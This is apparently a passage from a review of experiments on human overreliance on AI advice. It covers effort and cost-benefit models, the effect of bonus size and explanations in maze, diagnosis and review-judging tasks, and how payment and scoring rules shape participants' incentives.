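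People working alone were probably less accurate on the larger mazes, perhaps less accurate than the AI, as well as having to work harder. This is because the researchers dropped any easy maze that a pilot worker got wrong and any medium or hard maze that all six pilot workers got right. In the rule, a bigger maze therefore raises λ and probably lowers P_H. People may have accepted more suggestions on bigger mazes because solving them was tedious, or because they doubted that they could do better.

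The comparison between highlighted and written routes comes closer to isolating effort, because both describe the same path through the same maze. Written routes were no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty, as the model predicts if following fifty or more directions is about as much work as solving the maze. However, the comparison is weakened because the researchers placed all 170 newcomers in the written group instead of assigning people to the two formats at random. The highlight group also served in both experiments, so if its members happened to be unusually careful, both results would look stronger.

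In the group whose routes turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that overreliance can fall to zero and that people won't agree with an AI they know to be wrong. But the group had only 15 people, who saw about 45 wrong suggestions in total. If 18% of all workers would accept at least one such error, a sample of 15 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. The estimate of 39.8 doesn't measure the size of the effect, because log-odds approach infinity when a group makes no errors. The blue line also appears only when the AI is wrong, and a real system that could tell where its own reasoning had failed could correct the answer.

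### What participants would give up for an explanation

The fifth maze experiment was designed to measure how much people value explanations. Its 76 participants, 38 for each of two comparisons, chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The offer for the explained maze started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices, rising if the participant rejected it and falling if she accepted it. The number of credits she was willing to give up by the end was taken as the value she placed on the explanation. The method comes from psychology, where researchers use it to measure how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort.

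People valued highlighted routes 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (interval 5.2 to 28.7). On medium mazes, they valued highlighted routes 18.6 credits more than written directions (interval 9.5 to 27.8). A hundred credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes, so this second difference was worth a little under 2 cents a maze, though a typical crowdwork bonus may be no larger.

These prices reflect expected pay as well as effort, because participants earned credits by answering correctly and an explanation could help them find the right exit. The published formula for adjusting the offer also looks faulty. Someone who accepted the explained maze at 50 credits and again at 25 would next be offered 37.5, when the offer should have fallen below 25. If the software followed the formula as printed, it couldn't record any valuation above 75 credits, which would probably have made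 the differences look smaller than they were.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the model to account for earlier experiments in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance. In the food studies, for example, adding up a list of ingredients may take as much effort as judging the plate directly. This is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. The same team had previously registered two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one. They stopped both early because no large effect was emerging, and did not report the results. They disclose this in an appendix and suggest that five paragraphs weren't much harder than one, since many participants said they had skimmed for key words. Researchers can explain any null result this way unless they measure the effort first. They could do so by using the pricing method to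 choose a task before testing whether explanations help.

### What the rule assumes about people

People may have little evidence of how accurate they and the AI are. The maze workers had only their practice rounds to judge by, and those doing the easier version saw the AI make two mistakes in ten mazes. Such experience can change how often people check. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research in which people checked an automated aid's advice more after seeing it make errors. It also notes that copying an assistant can be sensible for people who have always found it right.

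People who overestimate an AI's accuracy may rely on it too much, however large the bonus for correct answers. In the three-pay-levels example, a worker who thought the AI was right 90% of the time would see no gain from checking at any S. She would need to see the AI's record. Overconfident systems can cause the same problem. In one simulation by Bansal and colleagues, an imaginary user who never made mistakes followed the rule with a model that predicted reoffending. She trusted the model's stated confidence and received an average payoff of 0.485, compared with 0.5 if she had solved every case herself. Bansal and colleagues warn that the policy they studied "can be dangerous" in real settings, because people who stop deliberating whenever the AI is confident will miss its unexpected failures.

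**People can overestimate how much effort AI will save them.** *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but other participants who did the tasks saved only 7.5 seconds on average. On the easiest versions, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working alone. People also overestimated how much mental effort they would need without AI. In the rule, these errors make λ too high, so people accept AI help more often than they should. Most of the unexpected delay doesn't carry over to a maze or a scan, because writing the prompt took nearly 49 seconds, whereas a decision aid's advice is usually already on the screen.

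Enough reward can make effort worthwhile, but it can't give people more time or attention. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who hand a task to the AI because they have too little of either to check its work carefully or do the task themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. That request makes sense under the model, because one validation study can inform thousands of decisions, while explanations take time for every patient.

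In the maze study, people on flat pay caught many of the AI's errors when checking was easy. This contradicts the model's assumption that only pay makes people want to be right, which implies that everyone on flat pay would accept whatever the AI suggested. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes. Others may have worried about their standing on Prolific, since the study admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95%, and a rejected submission could lower their rating.

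The simplest fix is to count such motives as part of S. A flat-pay study would then have an S above zero and might fall in the middle range of the example, where an explanation raises accuracy. This would explain the maze results but make the model harder to use, because a researcher couldn't determine S from the pay alone.

### Strategic choice or cognitive bias

Vasconcelos and colleagues present overreliance as a strategic choice. They contrast this with the view that it comes from cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the first answer or accepting a quick intuition without reasoning further. They point out that people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss, and that they override a virtual assistant when it misunderstands them. These examples show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but they don't rule out cognitive biases, because a bias doesn't have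 to operate every time and the assistant's mistake is obvious.

The two views also overlap. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people as weighing costs and benefits subconsciously, so a "strategic" choice need not be deliberate. A habit people formed because checking was seldom worthwhile would look much the same. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on automated aids, links complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention, which an economist could describe as a high cost of checking. Some interventions force people to wait or think before they see the AI's explanation. Researchers designed these to interrupt biased thinking, but Vasconcelos and colleagues treat them as a way of raising the cost of relying on the AI.

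The experiments on effort do little to settle the dispute, because almost any change that reduces the effort of finding an error also makes the error more noticeable. A route that turns blue takes little effort to check, as the strategic account requires, but it would also catch the eye of someone who had no intention of checking. Changing the reward avoids this problem because the screen stays the same.

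In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) varied rewards over a range that few studies of AI could afford. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that usually produce four well-known reasoning errors, including anchoring. Some students had no incentive, some had ordinary laboratory payments, and some could earn more than a month's income. The very high stakes increased response times by 40%, so the students were evidently trying harder. But their performance improved only slightly or not at all, and the money did not come close to removing the bias in any of the tasks. Performance improved most where students relied less on a first intuition.

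None of these problems involved an AI, but the result shows that effort and bias can both affect the same person. A reward can make people think more, which helps only if more thinking can reveal the mistake. It can in a maze, but a doctor who has already seen an AI's diagnosis may think about a scan for longer and still see what the AI led her to expect.

There is also some evidence that people use chatbots out of habit. In their third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without a chatbot, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Using the chatbot also made people more convinced that it was faster, even though it saved no time. If they had been learning how long it really took, they should have become less likely to choose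 it. Part of the increase in use could still reflect a real saving, since people who had just used the chatbot no longer had to work out how to use it.

Measuring time and errors together would help separate these explanations. Suppose researchers raise S and change nothing else. If people take longer and catch more of the AI's errors, they had been holding back effort that would have helped. If they take longer but accept the same errors, as the Nairobi results would suggest happens with anchoring, a lack of effort wasn't the problem. If neither changes, the cause may be habit, or people may believe the AI is more accurate than they are, so researchers would also have to ask participants what accuracy they expect.

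Changing the reward halfway through a session would help show whether people weigh effort against reward or act out of habit. People who weigh the two should adjust as soon as they learn the new rate, while a habit should persist for a while. The pricing method could also test the strategic account for individual participants. Those who would give up the most pay for an explanation should show the largest drop in overreliance when they get one, but Vasconcelos and colleagues compare only group averages from separate experiments. Their best evidence for strategic choice is the fourth maze experiment, in which a larger bonus for each correct answer reduced overreliance.

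## Experiments that changed how much was at stake

If a researcher raises the reward for a right answer and changes nothing on the screen, any change in behaviour should come from the reward. A few experiments with AI advice have done this or something close to it, with conflicting results. In a maze task, a larger bonus made people better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, but in a diagnosis task, people with more at stake accepted more wrong answers from the AI. In the largest experiment, with almost 2,000 participants, a bonus made no significant difference.

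### One cent or fifty cents a maze

In their fourth maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 people only hard mazes. A correct answer earned 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. The researchers added one wrong suggestion to the three in their earlier hard sessions so that the two halves of the session would be the same length. This brought the total to sixteen mazes, four of them with wrong suggestions, presumably two at each rate.

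People accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. The estimated difference is 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If this is in log-odds, like the earlier estimates, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer at 1 cent would then have about a 28% chance at 50 cents (interval roughly 19% to 40%).

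In this task, whose explanation shows exactly where the AI went wrong, the highlighted route had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by fifty. Its estimate is 2.47 (interval 1.72 to 3.36), which would take the same person from 50% to about 8%.

The fiftyfold increase probably overstates how much the total stakes changed, because some participants also enjoyed the mazes or cared about their standing on Prolific. If those motives were already worth 25 cents a maze to a participant, the total value of being right would have risen from 26 cents to 75, or about threefold. This may be why the increase in the bonus had only a moderate effect.

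Giving each person both rates may also have made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary study. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge money against a reference point. Someone who might have tried reasonably hard if 1 cent a maze were the only offer may feel that it isn't worth the effort after they have earned 50 cents. Most user studies pay one rate throughout, so their participants don't make this comparison. Comparing only the first half of each session would avoid the problem, but it would leave about two wrong suggestions per person to analyze.

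The published results for this experiment cover overreliance but not response times or overall accuracy. People may have checked more carefully for 50 cents, which is the more natural reading, or they may have become more suspicious of the AI in general and rejected more of its right answers, which would show up as underreliance.

### Whether an explanation helps more when more is at stake

When evaluating explanations, it matters more whether a bonus changes how much the explanation helps than whether it reduces overreliance. If the explanation's benefit does depend on the bonus, we can't learn from a study with low pay how well the explanation would work for someone with more to lose.

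Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test whether the effect of the highlighted route depended on the bonus, although their maze experiment had the four groups of answers needed to do so. They fitted one model for the bonus, which averages over people with and without the highlighted route, and another for the route, which averages over both bonuses. Neither model has the interaction term needed to test this. They had included such a term in their first maze experiment, for task difficulty and explanations, so their method allowed one here and leaving it out was a choice.

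The published estimates still let us calculate the rates to expect if there were no interaction. The 50% in the table below is invented, and the other rates follow from the two estimates, assuming the highlighted route changes the odds by the same factor at both rates.

| | 1 cent per maze | 50 cents per maze |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, no explanation | 50% | 28% |
| Wrong answers accepted, highlighted route | 8% | 3% |
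| Reduction due to the route | 42 points | 25 points |

On the log-odds scale, the explanation has the same effect in both columns. But it prevents 42 out of every 100 mistakes at the lower pay rate and only 25 at the higher one, because better-paid people catch more of the errors without it. A study with low pay would therefore overstate how many errors the explanation prevents.

The opposite happened at 5 cents in the earlier example with three levels of pay, where nobody read the explanation and its benefit disappeared. The benefit won't show up in a study if the reward is too small for anyone to check. If the reward is just large enough for people to check with the explanation but not without it, the measured benefit will include catching errors that better-motivated people would have caught anyway.

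Even if the researchers had tested the interaction, 114 people would probably have been too few. Judging from the published interval, their estimate would have been uncertain by about one unit of log-odds in either direction, so they could easily have missed an interaction as large as the effect of the bonus. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the bonus effect would take about four times as many people, and possibly more, because people who saw the route accepted few wrong answers, which leaves little room for improvement.

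A cruder check is to compare the maze experiments with each other. The highlighted route reduced overreliance on hard mazes by 1.74 with flat pay and by 2.47 in the experiment with bonuses. One would expect a larger reduction with bonuses if reward makes people use explanations more, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) also combined rewards with explanations, in a task where checking is much harder. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and then confirmed or changed their answer. Some received fixed pay, while others lost part of a bonus for each mistake. In one set of eight reviews, each mistake cost 80 cents out of $2, and in the other set it cost 10 cents out of $1. The first experiment had 85 participants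 and no explanations. In the second, 76 participants also saw highlighted words chosen by LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction.

The researchers measured how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people whose first answer was right kept it when the advice was wrong.

| Compared with fixed pay | 80 cents lost per mistake | 10 cents lost per mistake |
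|---|---|---|
| Switching to good advice, no explanation | More often (*p* = .008) | No significant difference (*p* = .530) |
| Resisting bad advice, no explanation | No significant difference (*p* = .995) | Less often (*p* = .013) |
| Switching to good advice, highlighted words | No significant difference (*p* = .553) | No significant difference (*p* = .261) |
| Resisting bad advice, highlighted words | No significant difference | Less often (*p* = .009) |

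Haduong and Smith conclude that explanations made people on fixed pay as good at taking good advice as people with high stakes, but also led people under pressure to trust the AI too much. The data only weakly support this. The significant differences have effect sizes of about 0.02 on a scale that runs to 1. With so few participants, an effect that small could reach *p* = .008 only if the test treated each judgement, rather than each person, as a separate data point. The result for high stakes was significant without explanations but not with them, which doesn't establish that the two results differ. In a regression that included both pay and explanations, explanations didn't significantly predict either score.

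Participants apparently couldn't tell fake reviews from genuine ones. Their final accuracy was 48% or 49%, about chance for a question with two possible answers, under both payment schemes and with or without highlighted words as explanations. The researchers had selected the reviews so that half of the model's predictions were wrong, which means the model did no better than chance either.

A revised version of the paper adds time pressure and a second kind of explanation, a short text written by ChatGPT. The threat of losing money significantly changed how well people resisted bad advice, but only in the group that saw ChatGPT's explanations (*p* = .016 after correction for multiple tests). The regression estimates suggest that resistance was lower under pressure and lower with explanations. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why a review was genuine or deceptive, so a wrong prediction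 could come with a fluent argument for it.

Of the results from these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that stakes change the effect of an explanation. It suggests, but only tentatively because the regressions again have no interaction term, that people with more to lose attend more closely to a persuasive but wrong argument, which would be a harmful combination.

### More time without better judgement

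An unrelated paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), reports an experiment in which higher stakes seemed to make overreliance worse. Participants used pretend X-rays to diagnose Blockies, computer-generated creatures made of eight blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the symptoms described in a tutorial, which participants could download and consult. They diagnosed forty X-rays alone, then the same forty in a different order with an AI's recommendations, 28 of which were right. Participants in a pilot study hadn't noticed the repetition.

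Johnson told the low-stakes group that the disease was mild and offered them a bonus of £1.50 for good performance. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, saw a warning on the screen and could earn a bonus of £4.50. Everyone received £4.50, but they learned this only after the task.

The raised-stakes group accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses (*r* = 0.27) and was no more accurate, although Johnson had expected higher accuracy and less overreliance. The group also took longer over each diagnosis when it had the AI's help.

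The experiment included no explanations, so it can't show whether stakes change their effect. Johnson also changed the money and the story together, so either could have caused the difference. The raised-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. The median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups, perhaps because everyone took the diagnoses seriously or because the scale had no room to show a difference.

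The statistical evidence is also weak. The analysis included only 52 people, 24 with low stakes and 28 with raised stakes. With groups of that size, an *r* of 0.27 corresponds to a *p*-value of about .05, and overreliance was the only one of the three performance measures on which the groups differed significantly. A related measure, how often people kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, had the same effect size and a *p*-value of .054. The difference in decision time is doubtful too. Johnson reports it as significant with an effect size of *d* = 0.44, but in groups this small that would normally give a *p*-value of about .12, so either the effect size or the reported significance may be wrong.

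Exclusions could also have affected the comparison. Johnson recruited 60 people and excluded eight, seven of them for low engagement. If the groups began with 30 people each, the low-stakes group lost six and the raised-stakes group lost two. Removing more careless people from the low-stakes group would make that group look more careful than it was.

Johnson's summary is that participants deferred more to incorrect advice as they took longer, but the model estimates suggest a milder result. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer was associated with roughly triple the odds of sticking with a correct answer when the AI was wrong. In the raised-stakes group, the interaction multiplies this odds ratio by 0.32, bringing it to about 1, so taking longer made almost no difference. Even this pattern may not be an effect of thinking time, because people also take longer over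 cases they find difficult.

Money alone doesn't easily explain the extra overreliance. Participants who copied every recommendation would have been 70% accurate. In the low-stakes group, they would still have earned about £1, assuming the bonus shrank steadily from its full value at 75% accuracy to nothing at 60%. In the raised-stakes group, they would have earned no bonus, because it began to shrink below 90% and was gone at 75%. Participants also had some evidence that the AI made mistakes, since the practice X-rays came from a set of twenty in which it got six wrong. Johnson suggests that people unsure of their own judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share responsibility for the decision.

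The bonus may have discouraged some people, though. In the low-stakes group, a participant who expected to get 28 X-rays right would have earned about 25p for each additional correct answer. In the raised-stakes group, she would have earned nothing extra until she passed 30, and if she thought that was impossible, she had no financial reason to try. The "raised" stakes would then have been lower in practice for people who found the task hard. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the longer decision times, but those are uncertain.

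A less worrying explanation is that the raised-stakes group agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. If their acceptance rate had been 10 percentage points higher for both right and wrong recommendations, they would have made more errors on the 12 wrong ones and fewer on the 28 right ones. Their accuracy would have risen by about 4 points, which would be very hard to detect with 52 people. They switched to correct advice slightly more often than the low-stakes group (a median of 67% against 61%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

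In the much larger experiment by Enke and colleagues in Nairobi, students did take longer and improve little. They had no AI, so deferring to its advice can't be the whole reason that extra time fails to help.

### When rewards change nothing, or make people follow the algorithm more

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied whether people trust a model more when they are told it is accurate. They varied the stakes mainly because a critic could have blamed any null result on a lack of incentive. They paid some participants a flat $1.50 and gave others an extra 10 cents for every correct final answer.

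The 1,994 participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw the model's prediction and could revise their own. Everyone made forty predictions and learned halfway through how accurate they and the model had been. The model was right on 80% of the first twenty dates. At that accuracy, someone who copied all forty of its predictions would have earned $3.20 in bonuses, more than twice the flat fee, so the money wasn't trivial by the platform's standards.

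The bonus had no significant effect on trust, which Yin and colleagues measured by asking participants and by recording how often they changed their answers to match the model's. Each level of pay had roughly a thousand participants, which makes this much better evidence than a null result from fifty. But the behavioural measure counts switches to right and wrong predictions alike, so the total might not have changed even if the bonus had made people follow more right predictions and fewer wrong ones. The researchers also caution that much higher stakes, such as doctors' life-or-death decisions, could have an effect.

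In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) had almost 1,500 participants estimate prices with an algorithm's advice. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for better individual performance, and some competed in a tournament. The researchers found that both kinds of performance pay increased reliance on the algorithm.

The worry behind this experiment was that managers are often reluctant to follow algorithmic advice, even when following it would improve their decisions. If an algorithm estimates prices better than its users, an employer would want an incentive that increases their reliance on it.

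Two older studies, by Arkes and colleagues in 1986 and by Ashton in 1990, had found the reverse. Financial incentives undermined the possible benefits of using an algorithm, apparently because they encouraged people to put effort into their own judgements when they would have done better to follow the algorithm. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of the price experiment, describes these results as paradoxical. They are an important counterexample to the idea that people always use AI better when pay makes them try harder.

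### The results side by side

The table gives the effect of the higher stakes in each experiment. A dash marks a measure that the comparison leaves out.

| Study and task | Contrast in stakes | Explanation | Effort | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, hard mazes | 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | None or highlighted route | – | Fewer wrong answers accepted | – |
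| Johnson, pretend X-rays | £1.50 and mild disease, or £4.50 and life-threatening disease | None | Longer decisions | More wrong answers accepted | No significant difference |
| Haduong and Smith, fake hotel reviews, first experiment | Fixed pay, or a loss of 10 or 80 cents per mistake | None | No significant difference | Good advice taken more often at 80 cents, bad advice resisted less often at 10 cents | No significant difference |
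| Haduong and Smith, second experiment | Same | Highlighted words | – | Bad advice resisted less often at 10 cents | No significant difference |
| Yin and colleagues, speed dates | Flat $1.50, or an extra 10 cents per correct answer | None | – | No significant difference | – |
| Greiner and colleagues, price estimates | Fixed pay, individual performance pay or a tournament | – | – | More reliance on the algorithm | – |
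| Enke and colleagues, reasoning problems | No incentive, laboratory pay or over a month's income | No AI | 40% longer at the highest stakes | No AI | Slight or no improvement |

### What might reconcile the results

One possibility is that a larger reward pushes people towards whichever answer they think is more likely to be right, their own or the AI's. The acceptance rule from the cost-benefit model says that effort makes people too willing to accept the AI's answer and that higher stakes reduce this effect. It has no reason for people to reject an AI that is more accurate than they are. But people may like using their own judgement, or may dislike taking instructions from a machine. If that preference is worth an amount *k*, then a person accepts the AI's answer when:

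(P_AI − P_H) × S ≥ *k* − λ

As before, P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, S is the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer, and λ is the effort cost of solving the case. As S grows, the difference in accuracy eventually outweighs both preference and effort. Suppose the AI is 10 percentage points more accurate than the person, her preference for her own judgement is worth 4 cents and the effort of solving the case is worth 1 cent. She accepts the AI's answer only if S is at least 30 cents, and otherwise uses her own, less accurate answer.

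This would explain why incentives increased reliance on the price algorithm, if participants thought it was better than they were. It would also explain the older results if those participants wrongly believed they could beat the algorithm by trying harder. In the mazes, participants could find the right exit with enough effort, so the same reward would make them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

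This explanation depends on the accuracy people expect from the model rather than its true accuracy, so it is easy to adapt to almost any result after the fact. The speed-dating experiment could help test it. Yin and colleagues told different groups that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave them no figure. If the explanation is right, the bonus should have made people less willing to follow a 60% model if they thought they could do better, and more willing to follow a 95% model. These effects could cancel out in an overall comparison. Comparing the decisions that the bonus and flat-pay groups made before seeing how the model performed, at each level of stated accuracy, would show whether that happened.

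Whether people can check the answer probably matters too. The mazes are the only task in which higher stakes clearly reduced overreliance, and in a maze, enough effort always reveals whether a route reaches the exit. The information participants saw in the other tasks gave them no similar way to check whether a stranger was romantically interested or a hotel review was fake. Haduong and Smith's participants did no better than chance, so extra effort could achieve little.

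The pretend X-rays don't fit this pattern neatly. Participants could in principle check a diagnosis by counting symptoms, but the raised-stakes group overrelied more. Johnson thinks the creatures were complex enough to leave people unsure of their own judgements. If so, people may struggle to check even answers that are checkable in principle. Researchers therefore need to measure how accurate people become when they really try, for example by giving a separate group the cases without AI, with plenty of time and a good bonus.

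A better test would keep the task the same and vary how easy the AI's answer is to check. Separate groups could get either the highlighted route or the written directions from the earlier maze experiments, with a reward of 1 cent or 50 cents. This would show whether reward helps only when checking is easy, and whether the effect of an explanation depends on the stakes, which has not yet been tested.

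The studies may disagree partly because they showed the AI's advice at different times. In the mazes, the AI's suggestion was on the screen from the start, so participants could avoid the effort of solving the maze by accepting it. In the speed-dating and hotel-review experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. They had already done the work by then, and keeping their answer took no more effort than changing it. The cost-benefit model then predicts that they will follow whichever answer seems more accurate, regardless of the reward. A bonus could still make people work harder on their first answer, but it would have less influence on whether they accept the AI's. It is therefore unsurprising that Yin and colleagues found no effect, and their result is weak evidence about jobs in which the AI's recommendation appears first.

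The size of the reward alone seems to be a poor explanation. If only large rewards improved judgement, the Nairobi students should have improved the most, since they could earn more than a month's income. They did try harder, so the size of the reward may well affect effort, but extra effort helps only when people know what to do differently.

The sizes of the stakes are also hard to compare, because the advertised amounts can be a poor guide to what a participant gains by trying. In the hotel-review experiments, a mistake in the high-stakes set cost eight times as much as one in the low-stakes set, but three mistakes out of eight wiped out the whole $2. Someone who guessed would have kept any of it only about one time in seven, and would have earned 9 cents on average, compared with 60 cents in the low-stakes set. Working hard enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 60% would have increased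 expected earnings by about 14 cents in the high-stakes set and 8 cents in the low-stakes set, so the stakes for a participant at that level differed by a factor of less than two.

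## What different bonus rules reward

Two studies with the same maximum bonus can give participants very different reasons to check the AI if their payment rules differ. We can compare rules by working out the best response to each, which is the way of answering that earns the most on average. Under some rules, participants earn the most by looking for the AI's mistakes, while under others they do best by copying all of the AI's answers and finishing early.

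### Paying for right answers

The table applies each bonus rule to a hypothetical study with twenty yes-or-no cases, in which the AI is right on exactly sixteen. Each rule can pay up to $1.

| Payment rule | Pay for copying all twenty answers | Extra pay for catching the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per correct answer | 80 cents | 5 cents each |
| $1 for more than 65% correct | $1 | Nothing |
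| $1 for more than 85% correct | Nothing | Nothing for one, $1 for two or more |
| 5 cents per correct answer, minus 2 cents per wrong one | 72 cents | 7 cents each |
| $1 if one randomly chosen answer is correct | 80 cents on average | 5 cents each on average |

The cost-benefit model already covers pay per correct answer, where the gain from checking is often tiny. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants earned 4 cents per correct decision, up to 48 cents. Raising their accuracy from 70% to 90% would have earned them about 10 cents more over the whole test. Participants in the pilot accepted 62% of the AI's wrong recommendations without an explanation, and 71% when the explanation was a predicted outcome. The explanation may have misled them, or it may have given them enough reason to stop checking because they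 stood to earn so little from it.

A threshold bonus can remove the reward for checking the AI's answers. Dressel and Farid's 2018 study of reoffending predictions, which Kaur and colleagues quote, paid participants $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65% of the answers right. In the invented study, which has twenty cases, a participant would need at least fourteen right answers to pass that threshold. If she copies the AI, she gets sixteen right and always earns the bonus. If she works alone and has an 80% chance of being right on each case, she earns it only about 91% of the time. Even at 90% accuracy, working alone carries a very small risk of missing the bonus, which copying avoids.

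The researcher would record that she accepted all four of the AI's errors, an overreliance rate of 100%, and would pay her in full. An explanation that exposed every error would earn her nothing more. This assumes she knows that the AI is right on sixteen of these particular cases. If she knows only that it is right about 80% of the time, copying has a 91% chance of earning the bonus, the same as working alone at that accuracy, and takes far less effort.

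Raising the threshold above the AI's accuracy changes a participant's best strategy. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants received $1.20 plus a $1 bonus if their accuracy was above 85%. The AI's accuracy on the four tasks ranged from 65% to 79%, so copying it would normally not earn the bonus. In the invented study, a participant would need eighteen right answers, two more than the AI. If she never rejects a right answer and has a one in four chance of spotting each error, she has a 26% chance of the bonus. If she has a one in two chance of spotting each error, this rises to 69%. She then catches one more error on average, which adds 43 cents to her expected bonus, compared with 5 cents under pay per correct answer.

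The higher threshold gives people who can't recognise errors at all a reason to gamble, because copying the AI earns them no bonus. Reversing two of the AI's answers at random gives them about a 3% chance of the bonus but lowers their expected score from 16 to 14.8. Some of those random reversals would look like healthy scepticism in the data.

Kaur and colleagues also quote a rule that pays 5 cents for a right answer and takes away 2 cents for a wrong one. If participants have to answer all 20 cases, this is the same as paying 7 cents per right answer and deducting a fixed 40 cents at the end. The penalty therefore increases the reward for effort but doesn't change which answer is best. It could have a further effect if people mind losing 2 cents more than they enjoy gaining 2 cents, as prospect theory, an account of choice under risk, predicts. Kaur and colleagues suggest building on this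 but say researchers still need to find out whether penalties work.

Penalties can change the best answer when some mistakes cost more than others. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, give the example of a person deciding whether to book a flight that might be late. Booking earns her $0.50 if the flight is on time and costs her $1 if it is late. Not booking costs her $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns her $0.80 if it is late. With these payoffs, she should book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. If an AI predicts that the flight will be on time and is 60% likely to be right, the chance of a delay is 40%, so she earns more on average by not booking. If the flight then leaves on time, a researcher who counts right answers will record underreliance on the AI, although her choice had the higher expected payoff.

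Paying for one randomly chosen answer avoids some of these complications. Lu and Yin (2021), which Kaur and colleagues also quote, picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct. For a participant who cares about her average earnings, this is equivalent to 5 cents for each correct answer out of twenty. Every case is worth the same, whereas under a threshold bonus she can stop trying once she has reached the threshold or decided she can't. However, she has to work on twenty cases to be paid for one, and a 5% chance of $1 may motivate her less than a certain 5 cents.

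### Paying for honest probabilities

Some researchers ask participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. They can then pay by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it didn't. Suppose the prize is 10 cents multiplied by one minus this squared difference. A participant who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects to earn, in cents:

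10 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²]

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when she reports what she believes. Economists call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Pay per correct answer lacks this property. If a researcher asked for a probability and paid 10 cents times the probability given to the correct answer, someone who believed 70% would expect to earn the most by reporting 100%.

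The Brier rule rewards honesty, but not by much. Here is what a participant who believes 70% would expect to earn:

| Reported probability | Expected pay | Loss compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 70% | 7.9 cents | None |
| 80% | 7.8 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 100% | 7.0 cents | 0.9 cents |

Reporting 80% costs her a tenth of a cent, so she would have to make that mistake on a hundred forecasts to lose 10 cents. The Brier rule also pays people well for doing nothing, since anyone who always reports 50% earns 7.5 cents per forecast whatever happens. And it gives people less reason to check the AI than a plain bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, which has the same maximum. If checking would raise her confidence in her chosen answer from 70% to 90%, it would be worth 1.2 cents under the Brier rule and 2 cents under the plain bonus.

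In practice, telling people about these incentives can make their reports less honest. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a version of the rule in which a better forecast earns a higher chance of winning $8. They told undergraduates the probability that a hidden urn was red, say 8 in 10, and then asked how likely red was, so the honest answer was the number the students had just read. All the students were also told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning.

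Students who could see exactly how each possible report would affect their chances of winning gave wrong reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who couldn't. When the true probability wasn't 50%, students who saw these figures moved their reports towards 50% in 28% of cases, compared with 6% for the others. This was tempting because it raised the chance of winning in the less likely case and barely lowered the overall chance. For example, if the probability that the urn is red is 80%, reporting 70% instead of 80% reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. Several students wrote that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize.

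A calculator that showed the overall probability of winning lowered the error rate to 32.5%, though the drop could be due to chance. Another group of students learned the figures gradually from feedback, and their error rate rose from 22% to 34% over the session. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review other tests and conclude that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage honest reports.

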